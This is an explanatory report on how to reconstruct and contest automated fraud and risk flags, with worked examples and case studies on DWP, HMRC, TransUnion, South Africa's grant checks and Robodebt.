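# Auditing automated risk flags: how to reconstruct why a person was classified as risky, and how to correct a mistake

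## How a person is flagged and what counts as an error

An automated risk flag is a software-generated label that marks a person as a likely fraudster, reoffender, defaulter or misuser of a service. Tax offices, benefit agencies, courts, lenders and technology companies use such flags to choose whom to investigate, refuse or cut off. The US Internal Revenue Service's identity-theft filters selected about 7.5 million tax returns in 2024 and 2025, according to TIGTA (2026), the inspector general who oversees the tax service. Of the returns selected in the 2024 processing year, 52% were legitimate, compared with 55% the year before.

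So more than half of those returns had nothing wrong with them, even though the filters may have worked roughly as intended. This makes risk flags hard to examine afterwards, because a reviewer may want to know what the system did, why the model gave that score, or whether the flag was right, and answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, an engineer can reproduce a computation exactly without learning whether the person cheated.

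### From record to consequence

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to check these requests for signs of fraud. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes most of the steps a request goes through.

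The process starts with recorded data, in this case the data in the claim. Software turns this data into inputs (also called features), each of which is one recorded fact about the person. The model computes a risk score from the inputs, using patterns it learned from the outcomes of earlier advances. Here the score is the probability that the advance is fraudulent. The system flags anyone whose score is above a threshold. The record does not list the individual inputs or give the threshold. DWP withholds much of the technical detail because, it says, disclosing it would help people defraud the department.

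A flagged request goes to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or refuses payment. That employee does not see the risk score or learn that the model produced the referral, and DWP mixes control cases in with the flagged ones to guard against bias. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying benefit claim.

Elsewhere, a flag can have consequences before a human has finished checking it. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which draws on 51 freedom-of-information requests about DWP's practices, reports that DWP suspended the benefits of 29 constituents of one member of parliament while a review team examined their claims. Many of them were single mothers from Bulgaria. By September 2022, DWP had suspended 177,638 claims in total and reinstated 7,221 of them. These totals don't show how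 many of the other 170,000 or so claims were fraudulent, because some claimants may still have been waiting for a review and others may have given up.

An invented benefit claimant shows the same chain at a size that anyone can compute by hand. Her agency's system uses three yes/no inputs, and counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0: whether she changed address (A), whether she missed an appointment (M), and whether her declared income disagrees with tax records (J, for the mismatch). The formula is

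score = 5 + 10A + 10M + 20J + 30AJ

Everyone starts with 5 points. The last term adds 30 points only when an address change and an income mismatch occur together. Her file has a yes for all three inputs, so she scores 5 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 = 75, which is above the threshold of 50, and the system flags her. But the income mismatch comes from another person's tax record, which the agency has attached to her file. Neither she nor the caseworker who opens the case knows this.

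### Rules, matches, scores and language models

Her formula is about as easy to understand as risk formulas get. Real systems vary a good deal, and the kind of system matters because different kinds go wrong in different places.

A fixed rule applies a condition that a person wrote down, such as an upper limit on savings, and makes no prediction. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) gives the example of Portugal's online benefit calculators, which let citizens work out their entitlement in advance using the same legal formula as the administration. When a rule gives a bad result, either the facts are wrong, the programmers misread the law, or the law itself is at fault.

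Data matching compares records from different sources that appear to be about the same person and flags discrepancies. DWP does this with other public agencies, banks and a credit reference agency. Matching doesn't estimate anyone's future or hidden behaviour, but it depends on both records being about the same person and period.

Statistical scoring uses past cases to estimate how likely someone is to have the property of interest. Frota distinguishes scoring formulas that a human can read from machine-learning models, whose logic exists only as learned numerical weights, and argues that people must contest each type differently. The distinction is useful, but he overstates it when he writes that the parameters of a machine-learning model cannot be observed at all. An agency that keeps its model can print every weight and run the model again, though a reader may not be able to interpret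 the weights. A readable formula doesn't help either if the authorities keep it secret, as Colombia did with the income parameters of Sisbén, its system for targeting social assistance.

Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, fit the chain least well. Such a model can read a whole case file and return a verdict and a written reason. It may have no fixed list of inputs and no score to set a threshold on, so an investigator has fewer definite places to look for a mistake.

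Many systems combine these. The invented claimant's income mismatch comes from data matching and then becomes an input to a score. The Dutch system SyRI, which a court struck down in 2020, cross-referenced up to 17 government databases to produce risk scores for residents of low-income neighbourhoods. Currie and Spring found that DWP documents and replies used "data matching", "machine learning" and "risk modelling" more or less interchangeably, so anyone examining a flag may first have to establish which method or combination of methods produced it.

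### Why many flags are wrong when the model works

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 are committing fraud. Its model catches 60% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system flags 610 people, of whom 120 are fraudulent. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the property the system looks for, is 120/610, or about 20%. The other 490 are false positives, even though the system has not malfunctioned. Honest people outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives. A flag is still informative and may well justify a second look, because a flagged person is about ten times as likely to be a fraudster as someone picked at random (20% against 2%).

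In general, if a share *r* of the population is fraudulent (the base rate), and the model flags a share *t* of the fraudsters and a share *f* of everyone else, then

precision = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If an agency applies the same model to a population where 10% are fraudulent, precision rises to 57%, with 600 correct flags and 450 false ones. If the base rate stays at 2% but the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, precision rises to 55%. Reducing false alarms usually involves a trade-off, because an agency that raises its threshold to spare honest people will usually miss more fraudsters. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. The model in the table classifies 94.3% of people correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

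Correct flags can be a very small share of real caseloads. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports DWP's disclosure that over three years its staff refused about 7,000 advance requests that the model had marked as high-risk. That is about 2,300 a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. This is not the fraud rate, because it excludes fraud that the model missed or that other checks caught. Outsiders also cannot calculate the model's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, because DWP has withheld the scale on which it uses the model and the total number of flags is unknown.

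DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), puts the model at 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random comparison sample. That ratio is compatible with almost any precision. If 2% of the comparison sample were fraudulent, precision would be about 6%; if 20% were, it would be 58%. The description of the sample is also unclear. DWP combined low-risk and high-risk advances "in equal proportions", but if flagged cases made up half of the sample, the ratio could not exceed 2. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction from each group or reweighted the result.

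A model's precision can also differ between groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it would expect and committed to retraining it.

DWP's assessment treats a flag as correct when a member of staff then refuses the payment. If that employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the assessment counts the claimant as a fraudster whom the model found. Staff decisions may be the best evidence available, but they can be mistaken, so a precision figure based on them includes any errors the staff make.

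Whether a flag is an error also depends on what the system is meant to find. DWP also flags Housing Benefit claims. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group that campaigns against such systems, compares the pilot with live use. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk cases that staff reviewed involved a wrong payment. In three years of live use, one in three did. A lower rate of wrong payments in the full caseload would produce a fall like this without any change in the model, but the figures do not show the cause. The figures also cover all wrong payments, a much wider category than fraud. If the agency overpaid someone through its own clerical error, flagging that person would be correct on this measure but a false positive in a search for fraudsters.

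### Three standards for a decision

Whether a flag was an error therefore depends on the standard we compare it with. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give definitions that distinguish the possible standards. Let $y$ be the person's true state, 1 if she has the property in question and 0 if she does not, and let a decision of 1 mean a flag.

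- The *normatively correct* decision fits the true state: $d^* = y$. The agency flags her if she is committing fraud and leaves her alone if she is not.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that her true inputs warrant at the chosen threshold. Write $x$ for those inputs, $p(x)$ for the real probability of fraud given those inputs, and $\tau$ for the threshold. Then $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise.
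- The *actual* decision comes from the inputs on file, $\tilde{x}$, and from an estimated model, $\hat{p}$. So $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1$ if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise.

"Normatively" here means by the standard of the decision-maker's own aim, and it implies no moral approval of that aim. The threshold reflects how much risk of a mistaken flag the agency will accept in order to catch fraud (philosophers call this inductive risk). Freiesleben and his co-authors regard setting the threshold as an ethical choice.

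The actual decision can differ from the warranted one because the file is wrong or because the model's estimate is off. The warranted decision can also differ from the truth, because a handful of inputs rarely settles whether a person cheated. Suppose 100 people have identical, correctly recorded inputs, and 20 of them committed fraud. A perfect model would give each person a 20% probability of fraud, so an agency with a 10% threshold would flag all 100, including the 80 who are innocent.

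When an innocent person is flagged, the flag is wrong about her, but her score may still have been calculated correctly. An auditor may therefore find no bug, and the absence of a bug does not show that she is guilty. A flag can also be correct by luck, as when an agency flags a real fraudster because of somebody else's data rather than her own.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes two imagined cases that show this difference. In the first, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or outdated data. In the second, a hospital model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans tend to take in less iron. His record is correct, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in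 which the usual danger is too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The model may be 95% accurate, and he has to argue that his case is among the other 5%. To do that, he needs overruling evidence, meaning facts the system never considered that would change the decision if they were taken into account.

The invented claimant is in Aisha's position. With the other person's tax record removed, J becomes 0 and her score is 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, well under the threshold. This shows that her true inputs did not warrant the flag, provided that the formula puts people on the right side of the threshold when its inputs are correct. (Her score is a count of points rather than a probability, but that is enough for this argument.) The agency can hardly object to this assumption, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out in a similar case, because rejecting it would mean doubting the model it relies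 on.

The corrected score does not prove her honest, because she might be committing a fraud that none of the three inputs picks up. Suppose instead that the mismatch was her own, because the tax office's figure covered an earlier job that she had left. Then 75 is the right score for her inputs, replaying the computation would confirm it, and she would have to provide evidence about the job to get the flag removed.

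Some complaints fall outside all three definitions. Someone might argue that 490 false flags are too many for 120 correct ones, or that an agency should not investigate people for moving house at all. These objections to the policy may be good ones, but assessing them requires examining how the system treats people in general, because one person's file can't settle them.

### Contesting a decision or changing one's circumstances

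A person with an unwelcome flag can seek recourse or contest the decision, and advice suited to one can be useless for the other. If she seeks recourse, she accepts the decision as valid and looks for what she could change about her circumstances to get a different one next time. If she contests it, she tries to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as aiming to change the person's true state along with the decision, so that a loan applicant who would have defaulted becomes one who will repay. Contestation aims to make the decision match the person's existing true state.

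Recourse makes sense for loans because an applicant can pay off a debt and reapply. It is often a strange thing to offer someone flagged for fraud. An honest person has no fraud to stop committing and can only learn to look less suspicious, and the same advice would be very useful to a fraudster. The problem is even clearer for the invented claimant. Her income mismatch is not a fact about her life, so she can't remove it by doing anything differently. She needs to see what is on her file and have the agency correct it.

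How much evidence the claimant needs depends on whether she wants a review or a reversal. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they base their account of contestation on the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that warrants a reversal. A letter from the claimant's employer confirming her declared income would probably be enough for a review. For a reversal, she would want proof that the tax record is someone else's, along with the score of 25 she gets when it is removed.

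The two papers also differ on how cooperative they expect the institution to be. Freiesleben and colleagues assume an agency that wants its decisions to be true and will follow its own principles when someone presents the evidence, though they admit that many real settings are less friendly. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial, because an institution that concedes an error may face liability or lose public trust. Their assumption seems safer for planning a challenge to a fraud flag. However, they simplify by assuming that the machine decides alone. Where a human has the final say, the claimant may have to contest that person's reasoning too. At DWP, a refused claimant can appeal against the employee's decision through the ordinary route, but there is no separate process for challenging the model that selected their request for review.

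## Rebuilding the decision from stored records

The most direct way to find out what a system did to someone is to run it again. In a replay, an investigator runs the original version of the system on the original inputs and compares the result with the flag on file. For the invented benefit claimant, this means entering three "yes" answers into the formula and checking that it gives 75. In a real agency, most of the work is finding the original version and inputs, and either may be gone.

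### Running the system again

A full replay has six steps.

1. Recover the records as they stood when the system flagged the person. For the claimant, these are her address history, her appointments and the tax record attached to her file.
2. Find the version of the code that turned those records into inputs. This code settles details such as how long an address change goes on counting.
3. Load the model that was in use that day, whether it is a readable formula or a file of learned weights.
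4. Find the threshold and any manual rules then in force, such as an instruction to exempt pensioners.
5. Collect the log of what staff did, including what they saw and whether they changed anything.
6. Run everything in order and compare each result with the stored one: first the inputs, then the score, then the flag.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) derives a similar list from an analysis of fraud-detection systems. For a machine-learning model, the list includes the versions of the model and of the code that prepares its inputs, any processing before and after the model runs, and the score. If an agency also applies rules to the score, the list also includes the threshold and the path the case took through the rules.

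The investigator should compare the inputs as well as the score, because different inputs can produce the same score. In the claimant's formula, an address change plus a missed appointment scores 25, and so does an income mismatch alone. The size of a discrepancy can still be a useful clue. Suppose the agency's file shows a score of 75 and a flag, and someone replays the case a year later.

| Replay gives | Likely explanation |
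|---|---|
| 75 and a flag | The stored program and inputs account for the flag |
| 25 | Someone has since removed the wrong tax record, so J is now 0 |
| 35 | The code counts only recent address changes and used today's date, so A is now 0 |
| 45 | The investigator has a version of the formula without the 30AJ term |
| 75 and no flag | The threshold was different, or a manual rule or a member of staff produced the flag |
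| A different score on each run | The program makes random choices or reads outside data that nobody recorded |

A match at every stage is good evidence, but not quite proof, that the stored program and inputs produced the flag. Two versions of a program can give the same score for one person and different scores for others. For example, the formula gives the same score with or without the 30AJ term to everyone who doesn't have both an address change and an income mismatch. An investigator can reduce this doubt by replaying a few hundred other cases from the same day.

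An exact match shows only what the system did. The claimant's score of 75 replays perfectly even though the calculation used another person's tax record. Solozobov makes a related point that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. He imagines a payment that scores 0.72, just under a review threshold of 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. A replay would confirm the score, but to judge whether the threshold was sensible for that type of payment, an investigator would need to know how the company chose it.

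### Why replays fail

Many databases hold only current values, so a caseworker who corrects an address erases the one that led to the flag. Keeping dates doesn't always help. If the tax office corrects its February figure in June, a database that files the correction under February will show the corrected figure for a flag raised in March, although the system used the original. An agency can avoid this by saving a snapshot of the inputs with every score, or by storing both when each fact was true and when the agency recorded it.

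An agency that retrains its model and saves the new file over the old one can no longer replay earlier flags. This could matter when DWP retrains its advances model. Records of the training data and settings may allow a partial reconstruction, but training often involves random choices, so a rebuilt model may score some people differently from the original. Some systems update continuously as new cases arrive, so the agency would need to know the model's state at the moment of each flag. Solozobov leaves such systems out of his general analysis because they make the decision logic harder to recover. Language models can also be hard to replay because the same text can produce different answers.

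Sometimes a supplier holds the records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. They recommend that organisations, when procuring a system, secure the means to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. An agency that waits for a complaint may have no right to examine the model that flagged the person.

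Flags that depend on a whole batch of people are harder to replay, even when every file about the person survives. Suppose the claimant's agency drops its fixed threshold and investigates the 100 highest scores each week. One week, 60 people score 75 and 90 people score 65. The agency flags everyone with 75 and has 40 places left for the 90 people with 65. Whether one of those 90 gets flagged depends on how the agency breaks ties, and the following week a score of 65 might be too low to be flagged at all. To replay such a flag, an investigator needs the scores of everyone in the batch and the rule for ties. Correcting one person's record can also get another person flagged, because it frees a place.

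If the agency breaks ties at random, rerunning the draw will normally pick different people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes how software can avoid this by deriving all its random choices from one small recorded number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the draw exactly. The agency must not be free to choose the seed, since it could try several and keep the one that flags the people it wants. The paper suggests drawing the seed in public or combining numbers from several parties.

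### Records of the whole process

These failures are much easier to prevent than to repair, so several proposals concern what an organisation should record from the start. Cobbe and colleagues want automated decision-making to be *reviewable*, meaning that people keep suitable records at every stage. They divide the process into four stages: commissioning (defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying the system), model building (from data collection to testing), decision-making (deployment, use and consequences) and investigation (audits and disclosure).

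A replay of the claimant's case would show that an income mismatch added 50 points to her score (20 directly and 30 in combination with the address change). It would not show who decided that a mismatch should count so heavily, or whether anyone tested how often the matching software attaches the wrong person's record. Those answers would be in the agency's commissioning and testing records, if it kept any.

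Cobbe and her co-authors took the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. A court can check whether the body considered the relevant facts and ignored irrelevant or inaccurate ones, often without understanding how the model works internally. The records therefore have to cover what staff actually did, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. At DWP, for example, a log of scores alone would misrepresent what happened, because the employee who decides on an advance never sees the score.

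Cobbe and colleagues advise agencies against recording everything, because storage costs would be huge, reviewers would struggle to find what they need, and the archive would itself hold sensitive information about vulnerable people. They recommend that each organisation work out who is likely to demand an account of its decisions and record what that audience needs. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the organisation's judgement, and the paper does not test its proposed framework on a real system.

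*Brain API* (2026) reports a small test of how much a fuller record can add, using software that decides which requests from other programs to allow. The researchers wrote six questions an auditor might ask and checked which ones they could answer from a record without rerunning the system. An ordinary log was enough for two: whether the software had admitted the request and why it had rejected alternatives. A fuller record, which also listed the options considered, was enough for all six, though the researchers had chosen the questions themselves. They also worked out the final choice from the fuller record in all 10 cases. That is encouraging but much easier than replaying a risk score, because the record already contained the ranking and the results of the checks, so they only had to pick the top-ranked option that had passed.

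### Fixing the program in advance

A complete archive can still be doubted, because the agency holds it and could alter the program or the claimant's file before showing either to a court. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments to rule this out. To make a commitment, the agency publishes a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string, but once the string is public, the agency can't pass off a different file as the original.

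Suppose that on 1 January the agency puts its formula and its threshold of 50 into a file, *P*. It picks a long random number *k*, called the opening key, and computes

*c* = *H*(*k*, *P*)

where *H* is a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Finding different data with the same fingerprint would take an impossible amount of computing. The agency prints *c* in a newspaper and keeps *P* and *k* secret. In March it flags the claimant, and it publishes similar commitments to her inputs (1, 1, 1) and her score of 75.

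When she appeals, the agency gives the court the program, the inputs, the score and the opening keys. The court recomputes the three fingerprints and compares them with the published ones. If the agency had since reduced the points for an income mismatch from 20 to 10, the fingerprint of the altered program would not match *c*. If all three match, the court can run *P* on her inputs and check whether the score is 75.

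The random key keeps the contents secret. Three yes/no inputs have only eight possible combinations, so without a key anyone could compute all eight fingerprints and see which one matched hers.

A commitment published after the claimant complains would not show which program the agency had used in March. Even an earlier commitment to *P* does not by itself show that the agency ran *P*. Kroll and colleagues cite US voting systems, where officials have used updated, uncertified software instead of the certified version. A court can check this by replaying the decision. The paper also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agency show the public that the committed program gives the committed result on the committed inputs, without revealing any of the three.

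In the claimant's case, all of these checks would succeed and the flag would still be wrong, because the agency committed to inputs that included another person's tax record and can prove that it used exactly those inputs. Commitments show that the agency consistently applied a fixed set of rules, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, but not that the rules are good or lawful, or that the facts are true.

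An agency can also refuse to open a commitment, lose the key, or publish a meaningless string. The court would know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and his co-authors suggest that the court could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. The threat works only if a court or regulator is willing to carry it out.

### Whether legally required logs would be enough

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and monitoring its operation while an organisation uses it. Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must keep the logs under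 their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Financial institutions include the logs in the records they must already keep under financial-services law.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender might therefore never have to keep these logs under the Act if its model was in use by the relevant date and does not change significantly. However, Mahale (2026) notes in *Causal Attribution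 for Agentic Decisions* that the Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026.

Even when the duties apply, a log could satisfy them and still be useless for a replay. Mahale observes that the Act lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by features such as their faces. It lists none for credit scoring. Even the biometric list would not be enough for a full replay, because it omits the software version and the threshold for a match. It covers only the time of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

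Article 12 can be read more strictly, because it does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the record-keeping duty into a set of checks, including version control that makes past states of a system reproducible. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, counts it as a gap if logs are not linked to version information in a way that allows reproduction. A provider that passed both checks would be much closer to a working replay. But *ComplianceAtlas* supports this check with a research paper, while it cites articles of the Act for missing events and short retention. A provider could reasonably argue that the law doesn't require logs to be linked to versions in this way.

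European standards bodies have drafted a technical standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, that may settle the matter. Their public consultation on it closed in August 2026. Mahale notes that the draft is not public, so its requirements are unknown. He also found that the European Commission, in requesting the standard, told the drafters to cover the elements of Article 12 but did not specify any log contents itself.

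The retention periods cause a separate problem. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but it only describes how the system works in general. The agency can delete the logs, which record what happened on a particular day, after six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires it to keep them longer. If the claimant learns of her flag in March and her appeal reaches a tribunal in November, the agency may already have deleted the logs.

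If her agency's system were high-risk, the agency might comply by logging the time, the score of 75 and the name of the employee who opened the case. To replay the decision, it would also have to log her three inputs, the records they came from, the code and model versions, and the threshold. It would also have to keep the old code and model files, because a version number doesn't help if the agency has deleted the file.

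## Checking the facts and rules behind a flag

After recovering the inputs behind a flag, the investigator checks whether they are true. This check is the most likely to expose a wrong flag, and it needs very little mathematics. The investigator lists every input the system used, traces each one to its source document, corrects any that are false, and runs the system again.

### Tracing each input

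The invented claimant's list has only three lines. The last column gives the score she would get if that one answer changed from yes to no.

| Input | Source | What the investigator finds | Score if changed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address change (A) | Her own notice to the agency | She did move | 35 |
| Missed appointment (M) | The agency's diary | She did miss it | 65 |
| Income mismatch (J) | Her declared income and a tax record | The tax record is another person's | 25 |

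Correcting J lowers her score from 75 to 25 and removes the flag. If the missed appointment had been the false entry instead, correcting it would have lowered her score only to 65, and the flag would have stayed. The agency should still fix an error like that, but the correction wouldn't be a reason to lift the flag.

J takes the most work to trace because it compares two records. The investigator has to check that both records cover the same person, period and kind of income, since two correct figures can produce a false mismatch if one is before tax and the other after.

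The claimant could hardly do this alone. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that people usually know only the inputs they supplied themselves. They recommend that agencies tell people what information the system used and let them make what-if queries, which run the system on altered or corrected inputs.

They also prove when such a query is sufficient ground to contest a decision. In the notation used earlier, with $\tilde{x}$ for the inputs on file and $x$ for the true ones, suppose that

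1. the model is sound, so that its decisions are the warranted ones ($\hat{d} = d$);
2. the claimant can prove that her true inputs are $x$ and not $\tilde{x}$; and
3. the correction reverses the output, so that $\hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x})$.

Then $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq \hat{d}(x) = d(x)$, so she received a different decision from the one her true inputs warrant. In her case, $\tilde{x}$ is (1, 1, 1) and $x$ is (1, 1, 0).

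No real model is right about everybody, as the paper's first assumption requires. But the argument still works if the model is right about her corrected inputs.

The second condition is often the hardest to meet, because the tax office has the documents that would prove whose tax record it is, and she does not.

### Mistaken identity

People get matched to the wrong records because organisations often have no identity number in common. Their software compares names, dates of birth or addresses, and somebody has to decide how similar these must be to count as a match. A loose threshold links the records of different people, while a strict one misses records of the same person if their name changed after marriage or was misspelled.

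The American credit agency TransUnion used a very loose test in a product called Name Screen. The Supreme Court's opinion, in vLex's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, describes how it worked. When a business ordered a credit check with this option, software compared only the customer's first and last names with the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report.

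Suppose software checks 10 million honest people against a list by first and last name alone, and one in 5,000 of them shares both names with someone on the list. That produces 2,000 false alerts. If the software also required the date of birth to match, probably none of the 2,000 would remain, because adults' birth dates are spread over more than 20,000 days. But it would then miss listed people whose date of birth is wrong or missing on the list.

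Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert in 2011, when a California car dealership told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and could not buy on credit. The alert, as quoted by JD Supra, read "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". The names did match, so someone who checked only the software's comparison would have found no error. Tracing an input therefore has to include checking how people interpret it.

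Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million and the Supreme Court then overturned (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021). Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to outside businesses during the period in question, according to the law firm Orrick (2021). The Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm and so could not sue over TransUnion's failure to keep accurate files.

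That decides who can sue, but the 6,332 files are still inaccurate. An investigator who checks an entry only after a refused car sale will find fewer than a quarter of these cases.

### Records with gaps

A record about the right person can still mislead if part of it is missing. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how this happened when HMRC, the British tax authority, searched for people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and claimants generally have to live in the UK.

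HMRC compared its claimants with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find people who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The data consisted mainly of passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so it included trips that people cancelled. This round also used only flight data, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did someone from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

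The input "absent for 12 weeks" was based on an outbound booking with no matching return flight. A missing return can mean that the person stayed abroad or that the data did not cover her trip home.

HMRC knew about these weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll system, PAYE, for signs of continuing UK employment and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches as a result. When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment immediately in each one.

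The Home Office search had also grown from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the expansion had begun. A longer search picks up older mistakes. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* gives the example of Sharna Vincent, whose family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter reached her in October 2025, so a 12-month search like the pilot's would probably have missed the booking.

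The latest official figures come from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and found about 9,300 (39%) ineligible. Around 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people who received an enquiry (90%) were eligible.

Neither total is perfectly reliable. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. The opposite error is also possible, because HMRC ended payments for people who did not reply, and not replying is weak evidence of living abroad. The ineligible total fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, partly because people who asked HMRC to reconsider sent more evidence.

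HMRC could have avoided many of the wrong suspensions by using its own records. When it finally ran a simplified payroll check in the autumn, it restored 5,327 payments, more than a third of those suspended for eligible people. This check was more lenient than the pilot's, so the pilot's version might have prevented somewhat fewer wrong suspensions. A payroll check also could not have helped the self-employed, who are not in the payroll system.

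Claimants, meanwhile, had to prove their residence with evidence that included return tickets. A family that never travelled has no return ticket to send.

HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated process, had decided to suspend each payment. But without the payroll check, those staff no longer had the main evidence that could have contradicted the travel data.

South Africa's checks on its Social Relief of Distress grant went wrong at a slightly different point, in how they interpreted the records. The grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income, which the government verified through automated checks of bank accounts and official databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that one test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. A deposit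 might be a loan, or money received on behalf of a relative, so an accurate bank record could lead to the false conclusion that the applicant had an income.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, after the government moved applications entirely online and tightened the process. Some of those who lost the grant may have had an income, so the fall does not show how many refusals were wrong. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote on 24 August 2026.

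### A wrong rule applied to correct records

Treating every deposit as income is close to a mistake in the rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clearer example because it could produce a false debt even when all the figures were correct.

The scheme looked for people whose reported income differed from the tax office's figures. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, when nobody explained the difference, the scheme calculated a debt by averaging. Software took the total income an employer had declared, divided it evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, and worked out what benefit the person should have received on that even income.

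In this invented example, a shop worker can claim a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The first $100 she earns in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (Australia's real rates were different.) She works full time for two fortnights without claiming, then claims for four fortnights while working occasional shifts. She reports every shift correctly.

| Fortnight | Actual earnings | Benefit paid, correctly | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on the average | "Debt" |
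|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | not claiming | $600 | – | – |
| 2 | $1,500 | not claiming | $600 | – | – |
| 3 | $0 | $600 | $600 | $350 | $250 |
| 4 | $100 | $600 | $600 | $350 | $250 |
| 5 | $0 | $600 | $600 | $350 | $250 |
| 6 | $300 | $500 | $600 | $350 | $150 |
| Total | $3,600 | $2,300 | $3,600 | $1,400 | $900 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation gives a debt of $900. The tax office's total of $3,600 is correct and belongs to the right person. The error is the assumption that she earned $600 every fortnight, when she didn't earn that amount in any of them.

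If the agency asks her whether the $3,600 is correct, truthfully answering yes would not protect her. According to the Royal Commission's account, part of which Self Employed Australia reproduces, the system averaged the income of both people who agreed with the tax office's figure and people who did not reply.

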